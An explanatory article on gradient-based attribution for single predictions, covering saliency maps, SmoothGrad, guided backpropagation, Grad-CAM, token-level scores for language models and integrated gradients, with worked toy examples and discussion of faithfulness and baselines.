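# Saliency and gradient-based attribution for a single prediction, and why most methods assume a classifier with one output

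## What it means to explain a single prediction

Attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine learning model by scoring each part of the input. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", an attribution method gives every pixel a number, which is high where the pixel counted towards that label. If a network rates a film review as positive, the method gives every word a number. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model. The scores can also show someone who has to act on a result what it was based on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who learns which part of a scan led a network to its finding.

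Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes. A chatbot's answer is a long series of such choices, so applying the methods to generated text requires some extra decisions.

### Classifiers and attribution maps

A classifier is a function. It takes an input vector x = (x1, ..., xn), which is just a list of n numbers, and returns one number per class. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, n is 150,528. The numbers that come out are the logits, the raw scores of the classes. They have no fixed scale and can be negative. To get probabilities, the model passes them through the softmax function. If S_c(x) is the logit of class c, its probability is

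P_c(x) = exp(S_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(x))

where the sum runs over all classes k. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. Because every class appears in the denominator, a class can gain probability through the weakness of its rivals. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0: the first has a probability of 0.67. Lower the other two logits by 1 each and the first class rises to 0.84, although its own logit has not moved. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose to work with logits for this reason when they generated images typical of a class.

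An attribution map explains one of these numbers, the target score F(x). For an input x, the map is a vector (a1, ..., an) in which a_i is the contribution of feature x_i to F(x). Sundararajan and colleagues give almost the same definition, but add a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. They include it because people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without the cause. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of explanation methods for language, describes the map as a function that takes an input and a class and returns one score per input feature.

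A feature's "contribution" could mean the change in the target score when the feature shifts slightly, the change when the feature is removed, or the feature's share of some total. The methods differ mainly in which of these they measure, so two maps of the same prediction can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

An attribution map can explain the score of any class, including one the classifier did not predict. One of the example film reviews in Madsen and colleagues reads "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its true label is negative, but the classifier gives "negative" a probability of only 0.18. A map for the predicted class could show which words moved the model towards its wrong prediction, and a map for "negative" could show which words favoured the correct label.

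### One prediction and the whole model

Attribution maps are local explanations, which means they concern one input. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example by ranking the features that matter most across a dataset. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which later work on gradients treats as a forerunner, started from this difference. The usual tools of the time selected features that were useful over a whole training set. According to the paper, decision trees were the only classifiers that came with explanations of individual cases.

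A small example in the paper shows that a feature's importance can vary between data points, which an average over the data would hide. Each data point has two coordinates, and the points of one class fill a triangle. A feature selection method will correctly rate both coordinates as equally important. Along two of the triangle's edges, however, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both matter only along the third edge and at the corners.

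Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as features. They explained the prediction for each of 4,512 test compounds with a vector of derivatives, one per feature, showing how the predicted probability would respond to a small change in that feature. For compounds in general, epoxide groups pushed the prediction towards "mutagenic". For steroids, the derivative for epoxide groups was almost always just below zero. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic, and the classifier learned this exception from the data although nobody had specified it. A global ranking of features would have listed epoxide groups as dangerous, which would wrongly explain the predictions for steroids that contain them.

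Local explanations can still be combined into a global one. When the same researchers averaged the derivatives over all test compounds and ranked the 142 features, nine of the ten substructures that chemists already knew to be toxic were near the top. The local explanations can't be recovered from the average, because averaging loses what was specific to groups such as the steroids.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep image classifiers, using a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and called the result an image-specific class saliency map. (In vision science, "saliency map" means something else, a picture of where people look first.) Their paper contains both kinds of explanation. In one experiment, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximize the logit of a chosen class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The resulting picture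 represents the class as the network has learned it rather than any particular photograph, so it is not an attribution map. In the other, they made an attribution map by ranking the pixels of a single photograph by their influence on the logit.

### Text as input and as output

Many attribution methods rely on derivatives, which require an input that can change by a tiny amount, as a pixel's value can. A language model's tokens can't change this way because they come from a fixed list of words and pieces of words, which has nothing a hundredth of the way from "hate" to "like". But the model's first step replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training, so these methods take the derivative with respect to the entries of that vector.

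Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed these derivatives for sentiment classifiers that represented each word with 60 numbers. For "I hate the movie", they obtained a grid of four words by 60 numbers, in which the row for "hate" stood out. A reader usually wants one score per word, so someone has to choose a rule that reduces each row to a single number. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. Other work takes the length of the row of derivatives, which discards the sign. Text also raises a problem that images do not. A small step away from the embedding of "hate" leads to a vector that belongs to no word, so the derivative describes how the model reacts to an input that no text could produce.

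When the output is also text, the model produces it by autoregressive generation, one token at a time. At each step the model takes the prompt and the generated prefix (the tokens it has produced so far) and computes one logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a selection rule picks a token, which is added to the prefix for the next step. For a prompt x and a response y1, ..., ym, the probability of the whole response is therefore a product of m factors, p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × ... × p(ym | x, y1, ..., y(m−1)). Each step is an ordinary classification with the vocabulary as its classes, and an attribution map can explain it. The prefix is part of the input at that step, so it can receive some of the attribution. Li and colleagues saw this in a network they trained to reproduce its input sentence. When the network reached "boring" late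 in the sentence, the words "plot" and "is" that it had just produced carried more weight than "boring" in the original sentence.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution map is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual standards for evaluating explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for distinguishing them in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they found that many researchers confused the two or did not state which one they had measured.

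Some evaluations draw a box around the object and measure how much of the saliency map falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the surroundings may also contribute to a prediction. Their own map of a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf gave scores to pixels on the leaf. If the network did use the leaf, a map confined to the butterfly would look better to a human judge but be less accurate.

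An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its prediction, so better human performance isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking marks, and their decisions would improve, even though the marks have no connection with how the model reached its answers. Such an explanation could do real damage in a courtroom, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but false account of its grounds may believe the model used those grounds.

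They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because people who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They rule out comparison with human-made answers on similar grounds. In the HateXplain benchmark, annotators highlight the words that justify their own verdict on a text, so the benchmark tests whether a saliency map agrees with the annotators. If a model reaches the same verdict through some accidental regularity in its training data, a faithful map should fail that comparison.

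We can still check a map against the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues came across an example with the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For the simplest of their three networks, the map concentrated on the second clause and gave almost no weight to "I hate the movie". But the network classified the sentence as very negative, and when the researchers fed it the second clause alone, it classified that clause as positive with high confidence. The negative classification therefore had to come from the first clause, despite its low weight in the map.

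Such checks are indirect, and their results are not always clear. When a map looks wrong, the model may be relying on something odd, or the method may have misdescribed a sensible model. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably separate the two. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, says that researchers can still assess faithfulness only through proxies, whose results vary between tasks and models, and calls its validation an open problem. Large language models have made it more pressing to distinguish persuasive explanations from faithful ones, since they can also justify their answers in fluent prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people often found these justifications persuasive even when the answer was wrong. It also notes that a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation,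 which helps someone looking for the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will ever be faithful without exception. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and a determined critic will find those inputs. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. They also point out that explanations in the form of a map assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. They do not endorse this assumption, and it can fail even in very small models.

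### An example with two redundant cues

Suppose a toy classifier scores film reviews for positive sentiment by looking for two words. Let x1 be 1 if the review contains "superb" and 0 if it does not, and let x2 do the same for "delightful". The target score is

f(x1, x2) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

| "superb" (x1) | "delightful" (x2) | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

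Either word alone gives the full score, so adding the other changes nothing. The formula also covers values between 0 and 1, which no review contains but which some methods need. Over that range, f rises at the same rate as x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. The formula is based on a small network that Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to illustrate saturation, where an output has reached its maximum and further evidence cannot raise it. The formula's only nonlinear part, max(0, ·), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard component of deep networks. Real inputs often contain redundant evidence too, since an enthusiastic reviewer usually uses more than one positive adjective.

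If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", f = 1. Deleting either word leaves the score at 1, so by that test neither contributed anything, although deleting both lowers the score to 0. If each word instead gets a credit of 1 because it is enough on its own to produce the full score, the credits add up to twice the score they are meant to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that two features with identical roles and identical values should receive equal credit. That rules out giving all the credit to "superb" because it comes first in the sentence, but it allows 0 each, 1 each or a half each. These answers differ even though we know exactly how the model works, because they rely on different meanings of "contribution". Each attribution method therefore has to supply its own definition.

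## Gradients as a measure of which inputs matter

The simplest definition of a contribution is sensitivity. By this definition, a feature matters if a small change in it would change the target score a lot. The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i measures the rate at which the target score F changes when x_i changes and every other feature stays fixed. The gradient ∇F(x) is the list of all n partial derivatives, one per feature, so it already has the form of an attribution map.

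The case for using it rests on the first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation near one point. If each feature x_i changes by a small amount δ_i, then

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + δ1 · ∂F/∂x1 + ... + δn · ∂F/∂xn

Each feature has its own term in the sum, where the derivative converts a change in the feature into a change in the score. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the derivatives together by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, changing each value separately would take 150,528 runs of the network, whereas computing the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

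### The gradient of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact at any distance. Take f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The classifier assigns one class where f is positive and the other where f is negative, so the decision boundary is the line f = 0. The derivatives are 3 and 4 everywhere, so the gradient is w.

A step along the boundary leaves f at 0. Therefore 3δ1 + 4δ2 = 0, which is the condition for the step to be at right angles to (3, 4). In other words, the gradient is the normal to the boundary. Now take the input x = (3, 4), which scores f = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so f falls by 5 for every unit moved straight towards the boundary. The boundary is 20 / 5 = 4 units away, at the point (0.6, 0.8). In general,

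distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where the double bars stand for length. Since the slope is the same everywhere, every input to this classifier gets the same map, (3, 4). An input with x1 = 0 still gets a 3 for that feature, although the feature adds nothing to its score. The slope of a deep network varies from input to input, so its maps vary too, but then the formula only estimates the distance. It would be exact if the score kept the same slope all the way to the boundary.

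### Explanation vectors and class saliency maps

Baehrens and colleagues took the gradient of a probability. If a classifier assigns the input x0 to class g(x0), their explanation vector is

ζ(x0) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g(x0) | x), evaluated at x = x0

This is the rate at which the combined probability of the other classes increases. A positive entry means raising the feature makes the assigned class less likely. For two-class problems, they used the gradient of P(Y = 1 | x) instead, where a positive entry means raising the feature makes class 1 more likely. For an input assigned to class 1, the two definitions give opposite signs.

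Some classifiers return only a label, which has no useful derivative. Baehrens and colleagues approximated these classifiers with a smooth function that gives each label a probability. Each training point adds weight to the label the classifier gave it, and the weight decreases with the point's distance from the input. A label's probability is its share of the total weight. They chose how quickly the weight decreases so that the approximation's labels differed from the classifier's as rarely as possible.

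The researchers tried this on a classifier that told handwritten twos from eights, and the stand-in's label differed from the classifier's for only 2% of the test digits. For some twos, the vector picked out the strokes that would complete an eight. The researchers also altered digits step by step in the direction of the vector, and some turned into the other digit, though the effect was weaker on test digits than on training digits. A drawback for faithfulness is that the stand-in copies only the labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, however differently they work inside.

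Simonyan and colleagues used the derivative of the logit. A pixel in a colour photograph has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue, and their class saliency map keeps the largest absolute value:

M_ij = max over colours k of |∂S_c / ∂x_ijk|

"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" argues that the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels should lie on the object. The method was tested in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. An algorithm coloured in the object, using the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object and the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background. The right box was missing from the network's five guesses for 46.4% of the test images, against 29.9% for the winner, which is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, without any boxes.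 Highlighting the object makes a saliency map plausible, but the map may still misrepresent which pixels the network relied on.

Taking the absolute value of a derivative discards its sign, and whether this helps depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that positive derivatives were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. A classifier may recognise a ball whether it is dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, and the derivative is negative in the first case and positive in the second. They also found that a few pixels usually have far larger derivatives than the rest. Unless the software caps these values, for example at the 99th percentile, the rest of the map can look almost black.

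### Gradient times input

A derivative gives the effect of a small change, but people often want to know how much a feature added to the score. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's own value gives an estimate:

a_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Setting x_i to zero means choosing δ_i = −x_i in the Taylor expansion, so the predicted fall in the output is a_i. For the linear classifier above, the input (3, 4) gets the scores 9 and 16, which add up to 25, the difference between f = 20 at the input and f = −5 at (0, 0).

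Gradient times input therefore has an implicit baseline of all zeros. What zero means depends on how the data is encoded. If black is 0, a black pixel always gets a score of 0, so the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, as Smilkov and colleagues point out. If the encoding subtracts the average image first, as it did for the network of Simonyan and colleagues, zero stands for the average value at each pixel, and black pixels can get nonzero scores.

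Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes saliency maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none there.

The scores can also jump when an input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). Just below x = 10, the gradient is 0 and x gets no credit. Just above, the gradient is 1 and x gets a credit of slightly more than 10, although the output is barely above 0. The remaining −10 goes to the unit's constant term, which doesn't appear on the map because it isn't part of the input.

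### Saturation

The two redundant cues, "superb" (x1) and "delightful" (x2), produce the score f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). If both words are present, 1 − x1 − x2 is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 after any small change to x1 or x2. The gradient is therefore (0, 0), and so is gradient times input. Neither map gives any credit to the two words, although they alone determine the score.

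| Review contains | f | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| "superb" only | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| both words | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A review with neither word has the largest derivatives, because adding a little of either would raise its score. A review with only "superb" lies exactly at the bend in the function, where the slope is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so it has no derivative there. The table follows the rule in the paper by Simonyan and colleagues, where a ReLU passes a signal back only if its input is above zero.

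The gradient is correct in every row, but it is the slope at one point, and a function can be flat at a point where its value is much higher than at points around it. Classifiers that assign a probability close to 1 are prone to this, because the probability has little room to rise. A similar problem occurs inside networks. Shrikumar and colleagues note that a ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, even though that zero may be what distinguishes one class from another. They trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, gradient times input misses GATA entirely, although the sequence could not belong to the class without it.

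Baehrens and colleagues had already encountered this problem in 2009, with three clusters of points side by side, the middle one belonging to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the explanation vector there is zero. They suggested using the second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. These show that the horizontal position matters, but not in which direction, since a move either way lowers the probability. This works at a peak, but they acknowledge that a completely flat region yields no meaningful explanation. The review with both words lies on such a plateau, where the second derivatives are zero too. Integrated gradients and related methods deal with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline instead of relying on the slope at one point.

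### Why gradient maps are noisy

The saliency map of a photograph usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, somewhat denser around the object. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, in which case the map is accurate but hard to read. Smilkov and colleagues suggested another cause, that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the input. A network built from ReLUs is a function made of many linear pieces, and its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the boundaries. The researchers took a photograph, added noise too faint to see, and tracked the derivatives of one pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

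If a slope holds only within an invisible distance of the photograph, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative. SmoothGrad, their method, makes n copies of the input, adds random noise to each and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε_j), where every entry of ε_j is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports the clearest maps when the added noise had a standard deviation between 10% and 20% of the range of pixel values, and little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, the SmoothGrad maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients, though this was judged by eye, without ground truth. The paper presents its explanation of the noise in plain gradients as a conjecture. The smoothing might work for other reasons, such as the added noise affecting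 different textures differently.

SmoothGrad also changes which function the map describes. The average of the gradients is the gradient of an averaged function, so the map describes a smoothed version of the network, and σ sets the amount of smoothing. This doesn't fix saturation unless the noise reaches past the plateau. For the review with both words and σ = 0.2, only about 2 noisy copies in 10,000 fall where f has a nonzero slope, so each word gets a score of about 0.0002.

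*AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the noise SmoothGrad adds to the input also introduces noise into almost every map it produces. This happens because some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of valid inputs, for instance with pixels brighter than white. The paper proposes adapting the sampling to stay within that range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for noisy gradients into those that add noise and those that alter backpropagation.

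### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation alters the chain rule at the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU received the input y on the forward run, and the signal R arrives at it from above on the backward run. The signal T that it passes down depends on the method:

| Method | Signal passed down |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
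| Guided backpropagation | T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the combined rule to picture what individual units in their network respond to. An earlier technique for this, the deconvolutional network, didn't work well on their network because it relies on a type of layer that their network lacked. Discarding negative signals removes everything that would lower the chosen unit's activation, leaving a sharp, almost photographic image. Springenberg and colleagues state that the method doesn't compute a true gradient.

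Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, gave a trained network a photograph of a tabby cat and made maps for the logit of the top class and for several classes picked at random. The plain gradient maps differed greatly between classes. The crisper guided backpropagation maps hardly differed, so a map for "tabby" would have served equally well for an unrelated class.

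They also proved that for a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class is being explained. A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network compares with every patch of the image. The condition y > 0 keeps only the filters that respond positively to a patch, and on average these random filters point in the direction of the patch. The condition R > 0 gives them all positive weights, so their sum approximates the patch. The plain gradient weights the same filters with random signs, so they cancel out into noise, which is the correct result for a network that has learned nothing. The proof doesn't automatically extend to trained networks, but the experiment with the tabby cat suggests that they behave similarly, and randomisation tests later examined the question directly.

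The rule also loses evidence in the two-cue example, where f subtracts the ReLU's output from 1, so the signal arriving at the ReLU is always −1. Guided backpropagation discards this signal and gives both words zero for every review, including the one with neither word, where the plain gradient is (1, 1).

### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) gave up fine detail to get maps that do depend on the class. They followed the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, rather than to the pixels. Each filter k in that layer produces a grid of activations A^k that records how strongly the filter responded at each position in the image. Filters this late in a network tend to respond to things like parts of objects, and the grid still preserves roughly where those parts are.

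The method first gives each filter a weight for class c by averaging the derivatives of the logit over the Z positions of the grid:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c / ∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

L = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Grad-CAM is close to gradient times input with the activations as the input, except that it uses one average slope per filter instead of a separate slope at each position. In the original experiments, the grid was 14 by 14, so the enlarged map is a blurry patch over part of the picture. It can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" comes from the cat rather than the dog beside it, but not whether the stripes or the ears contributed. To recover that detail, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map.

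"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" reports a test of whether people could tell which class a map was for. Each image contained objects of two classes, and 43 online workers saw a map for one of them and had to name it. They were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, where guessing would give about 50%.

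To test faithfulness, the researchers covered patches of each image and recorded how much the class score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these changes and the maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 is perfect agreement. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful. The comparison supports that ranking, though 0.254 is a weak correlation. Covering one patch at a time can also miss redundant evidence, as deleting one word does in the two-cue example.

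Grad-CAM helped Selvaraju and colleagues find a gender bias in a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The network reached 82% accuracy on a test set that was more balanced than the training set, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%. A coarse map was enough here because the researchers needed only a hint about where to look and could confirm it by retraining.

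### From a vector of derivatives to one score per token

For text, the two usual ways to reduce a token's vector of derivatives g to one score are to take its norm or its dot product with the token's embedding e, which measure different things.

For an embedding with d entries, the norm, or length, of the gradient is ‖g‖ = √(g1² + ... + gd²). If the embedding moves a small distance r, the target score changes by at most about r‖g‖. The norm therefore measures how sensitive the score is to the embedding, as a saliency map does for the pixels of an image.

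The dot product of the embedding and the gradient is e · g = e1g1 + ... + edgd. This is gradient times input for a whole token. It estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, so it has a sign: a positive token supports the target score and a negative one counts against it. The two scores are linked by e · g = ‖e‖ ‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient. An invented example with embeddings of two numbers shows how far they can diverge:

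| Token | Embedding e | Gradient g | Norm of g | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |
| "dull" | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 2.24 | −3 |
| "film" | (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 2.83 | 0 |

"Film" matters most by the norm, and "superb" matters least. The dot product gives "film" no effect and gives "superb" and "dull" equal and opposite effects. The score would change sharply if the embedding of "film" moved in the direction (1, −1), but the embedding has no component in that direction. Whether this move should count depends on whether the reader wants to know what the prediction is sensitive to or what the words in the text added to it. A move to the zero vector, like a small step away from an embedding, doesn't correspond to a real edit, since in most models no word has an embedding of zero.

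Both are still used with large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the norm. In one example with the small model LLaMA-3.2 1B, the prediction that a person was "liberal" was most sensitive to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The norm doesn't show whether "Columbia" raised or lowered the logit of "liberal". The paper interprets the map as a sign of political bias, which assumes that "Columbia" raised the logit. Replacing the word would test this assumption.

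In *ABLE*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 239 language models the same 1,200 multiple-choice questions and used the dot product of gradient and input to score every token of each question by its effect on the log-probability of each answer option. They chose gradient times input because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per question, and because its simple form let them analyse mathematically how stable the results are. To compare models that split text into tokens differently, they spread each token's score evenly over its characters and then added up the scores within each word.

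Wang and colleagues compressed the scores for all the questions into a shorter vector, which served as a fingerprint of the model. A classifier given two fingerprints could predict with 86.7% accuracy whether the models had a documented relationship, such as one being a fine-tuned version of the other. The best of the five alternatives reached 81.5%, although it did slightly better on another measure. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that attribution captures how a model depends on its input. The fingerprints do carry information about the models, but they would even if gradient times input gave individual words the wrong scores, as long as the errors were similar for related models.

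## Integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient times input gives no credit to "superb" and "delightful" when a review contains both, because it uses the slope at a single point and the score is flat there. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path from a baseline to the input, so they include the part of the path where the score rises. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT start from the target score and divide it among the units of each layer, working backwards to the input.

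### The integrated gradients formula

Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. A fraction α of the way along, the line is at the point x' + α(x − x'). The integrated gradient of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα

The integral is the average derivative with respect to the feature along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. A linear classifier has the same derivatives everywhere, so with a baseline of zero its integrated gradients equal gradient times input.

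For the review with both words, the baseline can be (0, 0), a review with neither word. On the line from there to (1, 1), each point is (α, α) and f = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2α). Both derivatives are 1 in the first half of the line and 0 in the second, so each averages 0.5. Each word's input changes by 1 along the line, so "superb" and "delightful" get 0.5 each.

Software can't usually solve the integral exactly, so it adds up the derivatives at m evenly spaced points:

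IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) Σ_k ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x')) / ∂x_i, for k = 1, ..., m

With 10 points, the fifth lands exactly on the bend, so only the first four fall on the rising half of the line and each word gets 0.4. With 100 points, each word gets 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of its correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. Each point requires its own gradient, so using 100 points takes 100 times as much computation as gradient times input.

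### Why the scores add up

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so the scores add up to F(x) − F(x'). To prove it, write g(α) = F(x' + α(x − x')) for the target score along the line, so that g(0) = F(x') and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) × ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) on the left, which is F(x) − F(x'). On the right, each term becomes the integrated gradient of one feature. Therefore F(x) − F(x') = Σ_i IG_i(x).

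The bends in a ReLU network don't affect the result as long as the line crosses them only at isolated points. A jump in the score would affect it, because integrating the derivative leaves out the jump. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found that completeness can fail for this reason in mixture-of-experts models, which switch between sub-networks.

Completeness also provides a check on the approximation. If the scores don't add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, the user can increase m. Completeness also puts the scores in the same unit as the network's output, so they can be reported as shares of it. For one molecule in a network that predicted activity against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other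 pairs −3%. A saliency map doesn't support such statements because its derivatives don't add up to a meaningful total.

### The axioms and what they establish

A correct total doesn't guarantee a sensible division. A method that gave the whole difference to the first feature would satisfy completeness too. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore require several other properties, which they call axioms:

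- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero score. If the function doesn't depend on a feature at all, the feature must get zero.
- Implementation invariance requires the same attribution map for any two networks that return the same output for every input, however differently they compute it.
- Linearity applies to combined models. If F = aF1 + bF2, the map for F must be a times the map for F1 plus b times the map for F2. When two networks vote by averaging their scores, for instance, the map of the average must be the average of their maps.

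Plain gradients fail the first part of sensitivity when the score is saturated. Completeness prevents this failure because, when only one feature has changed, that feature's attribution must equal the whole difference in the score. Integrated gradients satisfy implementation invariance because they use only the derivatives of F, which are the same for every network that computes F.

Other paths from the baseline to the input satisfy the same axioms. For the two-cue review, the path could raise x1 from 0 to 1 first and then x2. The score would reach 1 during the first stage, so "superb" would get an attribution of 1 and "delightful" would get 0. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal attributions to features with identical roles and values. On any other path, one of two such features is at some point closer to its final value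 than the other, and one can construct a function for which that feature gets the larger attribution.

The proof doesn't cover averages over several paths. Shapley values average over every order in which the features could change, and they also treat identical features equally. For the function min(x1, x2), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), however, integrated gradients give x1 the full credit of 1, while Shapley values give each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

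Later work found other sets of axioms that lead to integrated gradients. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, these results strengthen the case for the straight-line path, but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms also don't determine which baseline to use, although the baseline can change every score.

### What the baseline means

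Suppose the baseline for the two-cue review is (1, 0), a review that already contains "superb". The line to (1, 1) consists of the points (1, α). "Superb" gets zero attribution because its value doesn't change along the line, and "delightful" gets zero because the score stays at 1.

| Baseline | f at the baseline | "superb" | "delightful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), neither word | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
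| (1, 0), "superb" only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. The first explains why the review scores higher than one with neither word, and the second explains why it scores no higher than one with "superb" alone. An integrated gradients map therefore explains a difference in scores, and readers need to know the baseline to tell which difference it explains.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the map can be read as a division of the score itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, which a low score doesn't guarantee. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but if that photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the map would partly reflect the microscope. For object recognition, a black image or random noise would qualify, though they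 found that black may give cleaner maps. But with a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution, as they do with gradient times input.

Averaging the maps for several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them, though it still depends on which baselines are included. As *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains, the scores in the averaged map add up to the target score minus the mean score of the baselines. For the two baselines in the table, each word would get 0.25, and the total would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

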